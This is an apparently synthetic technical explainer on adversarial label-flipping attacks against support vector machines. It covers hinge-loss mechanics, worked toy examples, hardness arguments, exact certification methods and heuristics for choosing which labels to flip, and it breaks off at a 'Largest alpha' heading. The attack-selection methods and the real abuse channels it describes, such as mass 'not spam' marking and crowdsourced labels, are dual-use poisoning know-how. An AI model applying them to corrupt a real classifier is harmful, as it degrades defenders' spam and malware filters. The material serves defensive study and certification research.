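# Adversarial label-flip selection against support vector machines

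## Support vector machines, training labels and the attacker's budget

A support vector machine (SVM) learns from labelled examples to sort things into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. In adversarial label flipping, an attacker reverses some of those labels before training and changes nothing else, so the defender trains a worse classifier. Security researchers count this as data poisoning (tampering with training data), as distinct from evasion, where the attacker leaves the classifier alone and disguises its inputs.

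Machine learning researchers had studied accidental labelling mistakes at length before anyone looked closely at deliberate ones aimed at SVMs. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) began that work in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, which they called a preliminary investigation, and a small literature has grown from it. Its central question is which labels an attacker should flip when the number of flips is limited. The choice matters because random flips do an SVM little harm.

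### How an SVM turns labels into a boundary

Each training example i has a list of numerical features x_i (word counts, say) and a label y_i, which is +1 or -1. A linear SVM gives any input x a score

f(x) = w·x + b

where w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant offset. A positive score means class +1, a negative score class -1, and the boundary is the set of points where the score is zero.

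Multiply the score by the label and the result is the signed margin, m = y f(x). It is large when the SVM classifies the point correctly with room to spare, and negative when the SVM gets it wrong. Training penalises small margins through the hinge loss, max(0, 1 - m). A point with m = 2 costs nothing. A point with m = 0.3 costs 0.7 even though it sits on the correct side, and one with m = -2 costs 3. The SVM is the choice of w and b that minimises

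½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 - y_i f(x_i))

This is the primal problem. Minimising ½‖w‖² widens the band around the boundary between scores -1 and +1, which has width 2/‖w‖. The regularisation constant C sets how much the training errors count against that width.

Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, introduced this "soft margin" for data that no flat boundary separates cleanly. They wanted to minimise the number of training errors, but that problem is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows an efficient general method for it. They instead penalised each point by how far it falls on the wrong side of its margin. An attacker benefits because this penalty, the hinge loss, grows without limit the deeper a wrongly labelled point lies inside the other class, and moving the boundary can reduce it. If the SVM merely counted errors, a wrong label would add one error wherever it lay.

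Solvers often work on an equivalent form, the dual problem, which has one unknown α_i per training example in place of one weight per feature:

minimise ½ Σ α_i α_j Q_ij - Σ α_i, with 0 ≤ α_i ≤ C and Σ α_i y_i = 0

Here Q_ij = y_i y_j K_ij, and K_ij = K(x_i, x_j) is the kernel, a measure of similarity between two examples. The score becomes f(x) = Σ α_i y_i K(x, x_i) + b, a weighted vote of the training examples. Flipping label i changes the sign of every entry in row i and column i of Q except the diagonal one, and changes the sign of α_i's term in the condition Σ α_i y_i = 0. The kernel values K_ij don't change, because they depend only on the features.

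With the linear kernel, K(x, x') = x·x', the boundary is flat. The RBF (radial basis function, or Gaussian) kernel is K(x, x') = exp(-γ‖x - x'‖²), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. At γ = 0.5, two points one unit apart have similarity 0.61 and two points three units apart 0.01. An RBF score is therefore a sum of bumps centred on training examples, upward for label +1 and downward for label -1, and the boundary can curve around them. Flipping an example's label inverts its bump if the SVM gives that example any weight. Kernels also reduce computation. Cortes and Vapnik noted that a polynomial boundary of degree 4 or 5 over 200 features might otherwise need a flat boundary in a space of a billion dimensions.

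The dual coefficients split the training set into three groups, which work on updating SVMs one example at a time, such as *Incremental and Decremental Learning for Linear SVMs* (2007), uses for its bookkeeping:

- Reserve vectors have α = 0. They lie outside the band on their own side (m above 1) and contribute nothing to the score.
- Margin vectors have α between 0 and C and sit exactly on the edge of the band (m = 1).
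- Error vectors have α = C, the ceiling, and m below 1. The name misleads slightly, because a point inside the band but on the correct side of the boundary belongs here too.

A defender could delete every reserve vector, retrain, and get the same boundary back. Reversing the label of a reserve vector is another matter.

### One flip, worked through

Suppose a training set has six examples with a single feature, at x = -3, -2, -1, 1, 2 and 3, labelled -1 where x is negative and +1 where it is positive. With a linear kernel and C = 1, the clean SVM is f(x) = x, with its boundary at 0. The points at -1 and 1 are margin vectors with α = 0.5 each, and the other four are reserve vectors.

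Now the attacker flips the label at x = 3. The clean SVM still gives that point a score of 3, but its signed margin goes from 3 to -3 and its hinge loss from 0 to 4. In general, flipping a point with signed margin m changes its loss from max(0, 1 - m) to max(0, 1 + m). Keeping the clean SVM would give an objective of 4.5, with 0.5 from the band and 4 from the flipped point. Retraining lowers the objective to about 3.56 with f(x) = (2x - 1)/3, which moves the boundary from 0 to 0.5.

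| x | Label in training | Tainted score | Signed margin | Hinge loss | α | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -3 | -1 | -2.33 | 2.33 | 0 | 0 | reserve |
| -2 | -1 | -1.67 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | reserve |
| -1 | -1 | -1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.89 | margin |
| 1 | +1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | error |
| 2 | +1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.89 | margin |
| 3 | -1 (flipped) | 1.67 | -1.67 | 2.67 | 1 | error |

The flipped point went from having no influence to having the maximum that C allows. The flip also turned the point at 1 into an error vector and the point at 2, which previously had no influence, into a margin vector. Suppose clean test points fall evenly between -3 and 3, with the true dividing line at 0. The tainted SVM misclassifies every point between 0 and 0.5, an error of about 8%, while the clean SVM makes no errors.

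If the attacker had flipped x = 2 instead, the initial jump in hinge loss would have been smaller, from 0 to 3, but the retrained boundary would have been at 1 and the test error about 17%, twice as high. Six points on a line can't establish which kind of example is best to flip in general, but they show that the flip with the largest initial loss does not always do the most damage.

### What the attacker may do

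The standard notation, which Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), share with several later papers, attaches a switch z_i to every training example, with z_i = 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise. The label that reaches the SVM is then

y'_i = y_i (1 - 2z_i)

which equals -y_i if the attacker flips it and y_i if not. The flip budget L caps the number of switches: Σ z_i ≤ L. The defender trains as usual on the features and the labels y', which gives the tainted SVM. The attacker's aim is to choose the z that makes the tainted SVM's error on clean test data, meaning fresh examples with correct labels, as high as possible. Every candidate z thus has an SVM training run inside it, which makes the choice a bilevel problem.

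Most of the experiments on SVMs assume that the attacker knows the training set, the kernel and C. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022; first published in a journal in 2015) makes this assumption deliberately, to find out how much damage an attack could do. Its figures overstate what a poorly informed attacker would achieve. They may also understate the worst case, since the attacks are approximations and a better set of L flips may exist.

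Demontis, Biggio and colleagues, in *Infinity-norm Support Vector Machines against Adversarial Label Contamination* (2017), described a weaker attacker, who can only collect similar data, train a stand-in SVM on it and attack that, but they also ran their experiments with perfect knowledge. In *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (2017), Zhao, An and colleagues described an attacker who doesn't need to know the victim's model at all. This attacker computes flips against a substitute model in the hope that they carry over, but still needs privileged access to the victim's actual training set.

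The other assumption that favours the attacker is that every flip costs the same. The 2012 formulation allows each label its own c_i, described as a cost or risk to the attacker, and caps the total. But the 2012 experiments set every c_i to 1, and Xiao, Biggio and colleagues listed equal costs among the limitations of their study. The simplification probably overstates the effectiveness of some attacks more than others. A moderator can presumably catch blatant spam labelled as legitimate more easily than a mislabelled borderline newsletter, so an attack that relies on blatant flips would look less effective under realistic costs.

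An attacker may have goals other than raising overall error. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the availability attack, which lowers overall accuracy, from the integrity attack, which makes the victim misjudge chosen inputs (a spammer may care only about the spammer's own messages). *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers the narrowest goal, changing a single prediction with the fewest flips. For an SVM with a small enough C, that problem is easy to solve exactly, while raising total test error is harder.

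### Where attackers get at labels

Attackers can reverse labels without touching the data when a system takes its labels from users or paid workers. Demontis and colleagues give the spam filter as their main example. Mail providers let users correct the filter's decisions and retrain on the corrections, so an attacker can open an account and mislabel the mail it receives. PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files, also takes feedback from its users. Companies also buy labels from non-experts through crowdsourcing marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where nobody can vouch for every worker. Some paid crowds do malicious jobs to order, a trade known as crowdturfing. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues point out that the training data for crowdturfing detectors comes from the crowdturfing sites, whose administrators can pollute it.

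Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's defences against abuse, reported that advanced spam groups regularly mark huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to skew Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This shows that attackers have the access and the motive to flip labels. It is much weaker evidence about optimised attacks on SVMs, because Gmail combined several classifiers with a reputation system and the spammers flipped labels in only one direction.

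Bursztein recommends that defenders prevent any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data, for instance by limiting how many examples each user can contribute. Such a limit effectively caps the budget L, and an attacker needs more accounts to get around it. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert expected real attackers to control only a small part of the training data, although their experiments ranged from one flip to 60 in a training set of 200.

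### Why 50% is the worst error

The experiments in the 2012 paper use test sets with equal numbers from each class. An SVM with 50% error on such a set is therefore no more accurate than always predicting +1 or, on average, guessing at random.

With two classes, a higher test error is not always worse, because reversing a wrong answer gives the correct one. If an SVM errs on a fraction e of the test set, reversing all its answers gives error 1 - e, which leaves an error of 50% unchanged. Demontis and colleagues give a small example in which 18 flips among 60 training points raise an SVM's test error from 3% to 60%. Reversing that SVM's answers would lower the error to 40%, which is poor but better than chance.

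Xiao, Xiao and Eckert saw the same effect when they flipped the points furthest from the boundary first. With many flips, this rule pushed the error of RBF SVMs past 50% on some datasets. They considered this a weakness of the rule because the SVM had regained its predictive power. By their reasoning, an attack that raises the error to 50% and keeps it there is stronger than one that raises it to 65%.

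That reading assumes the defender measures the tainted SVM on clean data. A defender who doesn't won't know to invert its predictions, and suffers more at 65% error than at 50%. With even a modest set of trustworthy labels, a defender would notice either failure. Bursztein recommends keeping a "golden dataset" that any new classifier must predict accurately before launch. A defender who has one could invert the 65% SVM's predictions as a stopgap, but would have to discard the 50% one.

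The 50% figure also depends on the class balance. If nine in ten messages are legitimate, letting every message through gives an error of 10%, so a spam filter is already less accurate than no filter once an attacker drives its error above 10%.

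## Why the worst set of flips is hard to find

With the flip switches z_i and a clean test set T, the attacker's whole problem is:

maximise over z the number of points (x, y) in T with y f_z(x) < 0

where f_z is the SVM that minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 - y'_i f(x_i)), with y'_i = y_i (1 - 2z_i)

subject to Σ z_i ≤ L and every z_i equal to 0 or 1

The first line belongs to the attacker and the second to the defender. The attacker picks z but has no direct say over f_z.

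Researchers usually replace the error count with a surrogate objective that is easier to handle. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert use the total loss over the test set. A real attacker doesn't know where future test points will come from, so Xiao, Biggio and colleagues take the SVM trained on flipped labels and score it on the training examples with their original labels, using ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 - y_i f_z(x_i)). An attacker can always compute this objective, but it doesn't always rank flips in the same order as test error does.

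### Flips interact

The six-point example from the previous section (examples at -3, -2, -1, 1, 2 and 3, labelled by sign) shows why an attacker can't just add up the damage of single flips.

| Flipped examples | Tainted SVM | Boundary | Test error | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | x | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 3 | (2x - 1)/3 | 0.5 | 8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | (x - 1)/2 | 1 | 17% | 1.63 |
| 2 and 3 | -1 everywhere | none | 50% | 6.00 |
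| 2 and -2 | x/3 | 0 | 0% | 2.06 |

Flipping 2 and 3 together gives an error of 50%, not the 25% that adding their separate effects would give. The only positive label left is the one at 1, with negative labels on both sides, and the SVM minimizes its objective by misclassifying that point and predicting -1 everywhere.

By contrast, flipping 2 and -2 together does not reduce the defender's accuracy. By symmetry, either flip alone reduces it by 17%, but together they pull the boundary in opposite directions and it ends up back at 0. The surrogate still scores this pair above the single flip at 2, because the tainted SVM is less confident in its correct answers and the hinge loss penalizes that. The surrogate does give its highest score in the table to the most damaging pair.

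The worst set of flips is hard to find because flipping one label can change the α's of other examples. Flipping 3 turns the example at 2 from a reserve vector into a margin vector, so an estimate from the clean SVM of what flipping 2 would do is now out of date. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert conclude that choosing flips from the current classifier alone doesn't work, and that strictly the attacker has to evaluate every combination. Retraining after each flip keeps the estimates current but still commits the attacker to the early choices. The effect is exaggerated with six points, since a single flip is a sixth of the data, but the mechanism is the same in larger sets.

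### How many sets there are

There are more than 7 × 10^30 ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to search them all so they could compare their attack with the true optimum, but gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. Even at a billion trained SVMs per second, the search would take about 200 trillion years.

Exhaustive search is practical for tiny budgets. Choosing three flips out of 300 labels gives about 4.5 million sets, which a machine training a hundred SVMs per second can test in half a day. Five flips give about 20 billion sets, which would take six years. So for the budgets that most attack papers study, nobody knows the true worst case, and nobody has measured how close the flips that papers call "near-optimal" come to it.

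The difficulty of the search depends on whether the problem has some structure that lets a method skip nearly all of the sets, not on the number of sets alone. Picking the 20 largest of 300 numbers involves exactly as many possible sets as choosing 20 of 300 labels to flip, but a computer can do it by sorting in well under a millisecond.

### What the NP-hardness claims rest on

The literature generally says that the problem has no such structure and that finding the worst set of flips is NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for it would also give a fast method for every NP-complete problem.

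The evidence that finding the worst set of flips is NP-hard is weaker than the repetition of the claim suggests. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert point out that even the simplest linear bilevel problems are strongly NP-hard, but that result is about the class as a whole and doesn't establish that this particular problem is hard. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues call the task an "NP-hard subset selection problem" that contains SVM learning, without a proof or a citation. Containing SVM learning doesn't make the task NP-hard, since training an SVM is a convex problem that can be solved efficiently. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, repeats the NP-hardness as a settled fact about the SVM work.

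Writing flip selection as an integer program doesn't prove that it is hard, even though integer programming is NP-hard in general. Sorting can also be written as an integer program, and it is easy to solve. A proof that flip selection is NP-hard has to show that every instance of some problem already known to be NP-hard can be converted, in polynomial time, into a flip-selection problem.

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof of this kind for a related problem. The attacker wants one test point to get a chosen label and knows only that the victim uses some linear classifier. The problem is to find the fewest flips after which at least one linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the chosen label.

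Finding the worst set of flips is hard because vertex cover, a known hard problem, can be encoded as a label-flip attack. Vertex cover is the problem of finding the fewest nodes in a network that touch every link. Each node becomes a training example labelled -1, with a 1 in its own feature. Each link becomes an example labelled +1, with a 1 in the features of its two end nodes and another 1 in an extra feature that all links share. The test point has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it labelled -1. If the attacker flips neither end of a link, both node weights and the extra weight must be negative, so their sum can't be positive as the link's label requires. The attacker therefore has to flip at least one end of every link (or flip the link itself, which never takes fewer flips), so the fewest flips equal the size of the smallest vertex cover, which is two for a triangle of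 three nodes.

The published proof sketch has a gap. Its argument about negative weights works for boundaries through the origin, but Gupta and colleagues allow an offset b. With b = -10, node weights of 9 and an extra weight of 5, a classifier fits every label and gets the test point "wrong" with no flips. Adding enough copies of an all-zero training example labelled +1 fixes the proof by preventing b from being negative, so the theorem still holds.

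It doesn't carry over to a trained SVM, however. Gupta and colleagues let the attacker count on the most convenient classifier that fits the labels, but an SVM is one specific classifier and may well leave the flipped points misclassified. In the six-point example, suppose the attacker wants a test point at 0.8 labelled -1. By their measure this needs no flips, because a boundary at 0.9 already fits all the clean labels. Against the SVM it needs one, at the point at 2.

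Finding the fewest flips that work is closely related to minimising training errors, the NP-complete task that Cortes and Vapnik avoided by using the hinge loss. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute lower and upper bounds on the minimum instead of its exact value. For the lower bound, they split the data into parts, solve each part exactly and add up the results. The upper bound comes from a modified training procedure. On a set of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, their tool found that changing two labels was enough to get a "0" classified as a "4".

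For the soft-margin SVM itself, no hardness proof seems to be in print.

### When C is small, sorting is enough

The easy case mentioned earlier is finding the fewest flips that reverse a single prediction when C is small. The method for it in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, called ScaLabelCert, needs an SVM without the offset b and with a C small enough that, for every training example i,

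C Σ_j |K_ij| ≤ 1

Under that condition every α equals C, whatever the labels are. The slope of the dual objective with respect to α_i is Σ_j y_i y_j α_j K_ij - 1. No α_j exceeds C, so the sum is at most C Σ_j |K_ij|, which is at most 1, and the slope is never positive. Raising α_i therefore never makes the objective worse, so every α reaches C at the solution. An offset would break this result because it adds the constraint Σ α_i y_i = 0, which equal α's violate whenever the two classes differ in size.

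So flips no longer interact, because flipping one label does not change any other example's weight. The prediction on a test point t is the sign of Σ y_i K_ti, a vote in which each training example is weighted by its similarity to t.

Suppose the prediction is positive and five training examples contribute 0.9, 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and -0.3, which sum to 1.9. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution, so the sum falls by twice that contribution. Flipping the 0.9 leaves 0.1, so the prediction stays positive. Flipping the 0.7 as well brings the sum to -1.3 and reverses the prediction. Since no contribution is larger than 0.9, no single flip is enough, and the minimum is two. In general, the attacker flips labels in order of contribution, largest first, until the flipped contributions add up to more than half the original sum.

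This is fast enough for image datasets. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, the method proved that some test predictions survive any 1,000 flips.

How small C has to be depends on the kernel. With an RBF kernel on 200 examples, the row sums of the kernel matrix lie between 1 (when the examples share no similarity) and 200 (when they are all identical), so the threshold is between 1 and 0.005. The 2012 experiments used 200 training examples and C = 1, which almost always puts them outside the easy region. A C small enough to stay in that region can reduce the defender's accuracy. In cross-validation on CIFAR-10, small values of C gave accuracy competitive with larger ones, but those SVMs used features from a network pretrained on the same kind of images, which probably left them little to learn.

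### LabelCert: an exact answer for any C

Outside that region the α's change when labels are flipped, and an exact method has to track them. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) presents such a method, LabelCert, which also assumes an SVM without an offset.

The first step removes the inner training problem. For an SVM without an offset, the signed margin of example i is m_i = Σ_j y'_i y'_j α_j K_ij. The α's solve the training problem exactly when every example is a reserve vector (α_i = 0, m_i ≥ 1), a margin vector (m_i = 1) or an error vector (α_i = C, m_i ≤ 1).

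Because SVM training is a convex problem, any α's that pass this check are an optimal solution, so there is no need to run the training. A list of conditions can therefore replace the requirement that f_z be the SVM that minimises the training objective, which turns the two-level problem into a single-level one.

The conditions are still awkward, because they multiply unknowns by each other (labels by α's) and contain either/or choices. Sabanayagam and colleagues turn both into linear inequalities without approximating anything. Take the product v_i = α_i y'_i, where y'_i is 1 or -1. These two lines pin it down:

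-α_i ≤ v_i ≤ α_i

α_i - C(1 - y'_i) ≤ v_i ≤ C(1 + y'_i) - α_i

If y'_i = 1, the only allowed value of v_i is α_i, and if y'_i = -1, it is -α_i. The margins also need the product of y'_i and v_j for every pair of examples. The same method handles these products but adds n² variables, or 40,000 for 200 examples. For the either/or choices, each example gets two binary variables that record whether its α is at 0 or at C. Counting the label, each training example has three binary variables.

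The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which the objective and constraints are linear but some variables can only be 0 or 1. Commercial solvers fix these variables a few at a time and use bounds to discard whole groups of assignments. LabelCert uses the solver to push the score of one test point as far as possible towards the other class. If the score can't change sign, no set of L flips reverses the prediction. Repeating this with L = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives the fewest flips that reverse it.

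However, solving time can grow exponentially with the number of yes/no variables. Sabanayagam and colleagues mostly tested graph neural networks (networks for linked data such as citations), because a very wide neural network trained on the hinge loss behaves like an SVM with a particular kernel. Each network had 10 labelled examples per class, or 20 on one dataset. On two-class versions of two citation datasets, checking one prediction took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

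Later papers disagree about how large a problem the method can handle. The ScaLabelCert paper puts the limit at a few hundred training points. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, put it at two-class tasks with 20 to 40 labels in total. Gosch is an author of both papers and of LabelCert. The lower figure matches the size of the LabelCert experiments. The higher one may be reachable for single predictions with an easy kernel and a modest C, but those experiments don't demonstrate it.

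At the bottom of that range, with 20 labels, the method isn't needed. There are only about a million possible labellings, and an SVM on 20 points trains in roughly a millisecond, so trying them all takes under twenty minutes. Sabanayagam and colleagues say that brute force is infeasible beyond one or two flips, but that doesn't hold at this size. At 40 labels there are about a trillion labellings, and an exact program starts to become useful.

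### One prediction or a whole test set

In the small-C case, sorting gives the best flips for any single test point. But each test point has its own sorted list, and the attacker can submit only one set of flips for all of them.

Choosing one set of flips for all test points at once is NP-hard, even for the SVMs where the problem is easy for a single test point. None of the papers above gives the argument, which is short and starts from maximum coverage, a standard NP-hard problem that asks for the L sets in a collection that together contain the most elements.

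1. Each set becomes a training example labelled +1, with a 1 in a feature of its own and 0 elsewhere.
2. Each element becomes a test point of class +1, with a 1 in the features of the sets that contain it.
3. One more training example, labelled -1, also has its own feature. An element that belongs to four sets gets a value of 3 there, one that belongs to two sets gets 1, and so on.

The training examples share no features, so K_ij is 0 for every pair, and a linear SVM without an offset gives them all the same α whatever their labels. Before any flips, every test point has the same positive score, which can be scaled to 1 (four minus three, or two minus one). Flipping the label of a set lowers the score of each element in that set by 2, so one such flip is enough to make the SVM misclassify the element's test point. Flipping the extra example never lowers a score, so it wastes a flip. The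 number of errors after L flips is therefore the number of elements that the L sets cover, and a fast method for finding the worst flips would also solve maximum coverage quickly.

The hardness result covers SVMs without an offset, for any C, when the attacker knows the test set. It shows that the worst set of flips is hard to find for some datasets. Real datasets could be easier, and the result doesn't rule out a heuristic that does well on most of them.

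LabelCert has a second program for the whole test set, which adds one yes/no variable per test point and maximises the number of predictions that change. A changed prediction can also correct a mistake, but replacing the clean predictions with the true labels would make the program count errors instead. Solving the program took 4.2 hours on average on a two-class version of Cora-ML, a citation dataset, and up to three days in rare cases.

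Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, can maximise the test error directly by writing every step of gradient-based training on the hinge loss into one large mixed-integer program. The answer is exact for one starting point and one ordering of the data. It describes the model after a fixed number of steps, which may not be the fully trained SVM. They reached exact answers only for small linear models.

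The whole-test-set results from LabelCert show how much the two questions differ. For one common type of graph network on the two-class Cora-ML data, with 20 training labels and 50 test points, the worst possible flips did this:

| Flips (out of 20 labels) | Most predictions that can change at once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 4 | 56% |
| 5 | 56% |
| 6 | 58% |
| 10 | 92% |

An attacker could reverse any individual prediction on this dataset by flipping four labels, but no set of four flips reversed more than 56% of the predictions.

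The damage also stalls between three and six flips, and Sabanayagam and colleagues say they don't know why. One guess is that when the classes are of similar size, making the classifier give every input the same label changes about half of its predictions, and going beyond that means reversing its predictions, which takes many more flips. That can't be the full explanation, since some networks showed no such plateau on synthetic data.

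## Ranking rules that score each point once

The fastest way to avoid the search is to train the SVM once on the clean labels, score every training example, sort the scores and flip the labels of the top L. Sorting gives the exact answer for a single prediction when C is small enough that flips leave every α unchanged. For larger C, a ranking rule is only a guess about which examples matter, and two of the published rules make almost opposite guesses.

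### Nearest-first and furthest-first

An example's distance from the boundary is |f(x_i)| / ‖w‖. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every example, sorting by distance gives the same order as sorting by the size of the score, |f(x_i)|. Nearest-first flips the labels of the examples with the smallest |f(x_i)|, and furthest-first flips the labels of those with the largest.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared their own attack with both rules. Nearest-first represents a careless labeller who gets the hard cases wrong, and furthest-first a malicious one who deliberately mislabels the easy cases. The researchers measured the share of labels each rule had to flip to bring test error to 50%, on ten datasets with two kernels and three training set sizes. Nearest-first was a worse attack than random selection, needing more flips in all 60 combinations, and it needed more than furthest-first in 59.

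They attribute this to the soft margin's tolerance of small errors. Flipping a point with m = 0.2 raises its hinge loss from 0.8 to 1.2, which is unlikely to move the decision boundary much, whereas flipping one with m = 3 raises it from 0 to 4.

The six-point example (points at -3, -2, -1, 1, 2 and 3, linear kernel, C = 1) suggests a further reason:

| Budget | Nearest-first flips | Tainted SVM | Test error | Furthest-first flips | Tainted SVM | Test error |
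|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | boundary between 1 and 2 | 17-33% | 3 | boundary at 0.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 1, -1 | x/2 | 0% | 3, -3 | same class everywhere | 50% |
| 4 | 1, -1, 2, -2 | same class everywhere | 50% | 3, -3, 2, -2 | -x/2 | 100% |

With one flip, nearest-first does more damage. The SVM can fit the flipped point at 1 by moving the boundary past it, and every position between 1 and 2 gives the same training objective. But the next flip, at -1, moves the boundary back to 0. Nearest-first flips points on both sides of the boundary, so their effects tend to cancel, while the distant points keep their correct labels and hold the boundary in place. This fits the results on real data, where nearest-first had to flip more than half the labels on every dataset to bring a linear SVM trained on 200 examples to 50% error.

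Furthest-first depends heavily on the kernel. With a linear kernel, a flipped point can add a term of norm up to C‖x‖ to the weight vector, so distant points can have a large effect. With an RBF kernel, K never exceeds 1, so a flipped point's own kernel term changes the score by at most C anywhere. The highest RBF scores also tend to occur in the middle of a class, where many correctly labelled neighbours push the score the other way.

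Experiments conflict on how well furthest-first works against RBF SVMs. In the 2012 experiments, it needed fewer flips against RBF SVMs than against linear ones on all ten datasets at 200 training examples. In a later study, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues found that it did rather well against linear SVMs and poorly against RBF ones, and concluded that flips far from the boundary may not generally affect non-linear SVMs. Differences in set-up probably explain much of the conflict. The 2012 experiments fixed C at 1, and on three datasets the RBF SVMs seem to have started with an error of 35% or more, which leaves little distance to 50%. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues chose C and the kernel width by cross-validation, so their RBF result is the better guide to a competently trained SVM.

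Furthest-first also wastes some flips, because |f| ignores the label. A point that the clean SVM badly misclassifies, say with m = -3, ranks high on the list. Flipping its label makes it agree with the SVM and cuts the hinge loss from 4 to 0, which cleans the data instead of poisoning it. Sorting by the signed margin m avoids this with almost no extra computation.

### How furthest-first gets past 50%

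The overshoot is largest in the bottom row of the table. With four flips, the SVM learns -x/2, which misclassifies every test point, so a defender could get a perfect classifier by reversing its predictions.

Furthest-first flips points that the clean SVM classifies confidently, so their new labels agree with the reversed classifier -f. The first flips weaken the boundary. As more accumulate, the flipped labels outweigh the correct ones, and the SVM fits the training data best by reversing the boundary. The rule doesn't prevent this because its scores come from the clean SVM and don't change as labels are flipped. In the 2012 experiments, the boundary reversed with RBF SVMs on the datasets a9a, connect-4 and letter.

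The budget L is only a maximum, so an attacker who can run training a few times can flip the labels of the top 10 points, then the top 20, the top 30 and so on, retrain each time, and keep the set of flips that brings the error closest to 50%.

### Highest entropy

Entropy-based selection flips the examples that the classifier is least sure about. If the classifier gives an example probability p of belonging to class +1, the score is

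H(p) = -p log p - (1-p) log(1-p)

The idea probably comes from attacks on naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier popular in spam filtering, and not from work on SVMs.

An SVM outputs a score and not a probability, so an attacker has to convert one to the other. The usual way is to fit a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + exp(-As - B)), where s is the SVM score and A is positive. Suppose p equals 0.5 at the boundary, where s = 0. Then B must be 0, and entropy selection gives exactly the same order as nearest-first:

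1. The slope of H is log((1-p)/p), which is positive below p = 0.5 and negative above it. So H peaks at 0.5 and falls steadily on both sides.
2. H(p) = H(1-p), so entropy depends only on how far p is from 0.5.
3. With B = 0, the scores s and -s give probabilities p and 1-p. Two points at equal distances on opposite sides of the boundary therefore have equal entropy.
4. A larger |s| puts p further from 0.5 and so lowers H. Sorting from highest to lowest entropy is sorting from smallest to largest |s|.

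For example, when A = 1, a score of 0.5 or -0.5 has an entropy of 0.96 bits, and a score of 2 or -2 has an entropy of 0.53 bits.

If p rises steadily with the score and equals 0.5 at the boundary, entropy and distance rank the points on each side in the same order. For the order to match across the boundary, p also needs the symmetry in step 3. If a conversion without this symmetry gave p = 0.9 at a score of 1 and p = 0.4 at a score of -1.5, the second point would have the higher entropy despite being further from the boundary. If B isn't 0, entropy selection picks the points nearest a shifted boundary first.

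The evidence against nearest-first therefore also applies to entropy selection on an SVM. Naive Bayes has no margin and no α's, so the success of entropy selection on naive Bayes is little evidence that it would work on an SVM.

### Clusters and density

Some rules choose flips from the layout of the data and never consult the SVM. Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2019), in *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems*, attacked a neural network that detects malicious Android apps. Their method splits the training examples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, and then computes a silhouette value for each point:

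(b - a) / max(a, b)

where a is the point's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. A point with a = 2 and b = 5 has a value of 0.6 and sits comfortably in its cluster. One with a = 4 and b = 3 has a value of -0.25. The attack flips every point with a value of 0 or below, on the grounds that such a point really belongs to the other cluster.

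The number of flips thus depends on the data, not the attacker. An attacker with a budget of L flips could sort the points by silhouette value and flip the lowest L. A bigger problem is that the clusters may not match the classes. If they do, the rule selects points near the border between them and behaves much like nearest-first. If k-means has separated games from banking apps rather than malware from harmless software, the flips have no particular relation to the classifier's boundary. In *A Label Flipping Attack on Machine Learning Model and Its Defense Mechanism*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) look for "vulnerable" examples with agglomerative clustering, which starts with every point alone and repeatedly merges the closest groups. They report larger accuracy drops than earlier attacks caused.

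*Adversarial Poisoning Attacks and Defense for General Multi-Class Models* (2021) ranks whole clusters of training points. Its attack uses a model that represents the data by a set of centres, each given the majority label of the training points assigned to it. Changing the labels of just over half the points in a cluster reverses the centre's label, and with it the prediction for every input that falls in that cluster. Reversing a cluster of 20 points takes 11 flips. The attacker picks the clusters that do the most damage within the budget, which takes very little computation.

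An SVM doesn't classify by majority vote, so flipping half of a cluster's labels plus one has no special significance. An RBF SVM comes closest to majority voting, because its score in a tight cluster is roughly a weighted vote of the points there, and flipping 11 of 20 labels could well reverse its prediction. A linear SVM can't reverse its prediction on one cluster without moving the boundary for all other points.

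A flipped label has less effect in a dense part of a class, where many neighbours counteract it, than in a sparse one. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attribute the vulnerability of RBF SVMs to the kernel spreading the examples out so sparsely that a single flip can change the boundary a lot. Consistent with this, the share of labels an attacker had to flip generally rose with the size of the training set for RBF SVMs but stayed roughly constant for linear ones.

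### Largest alpha

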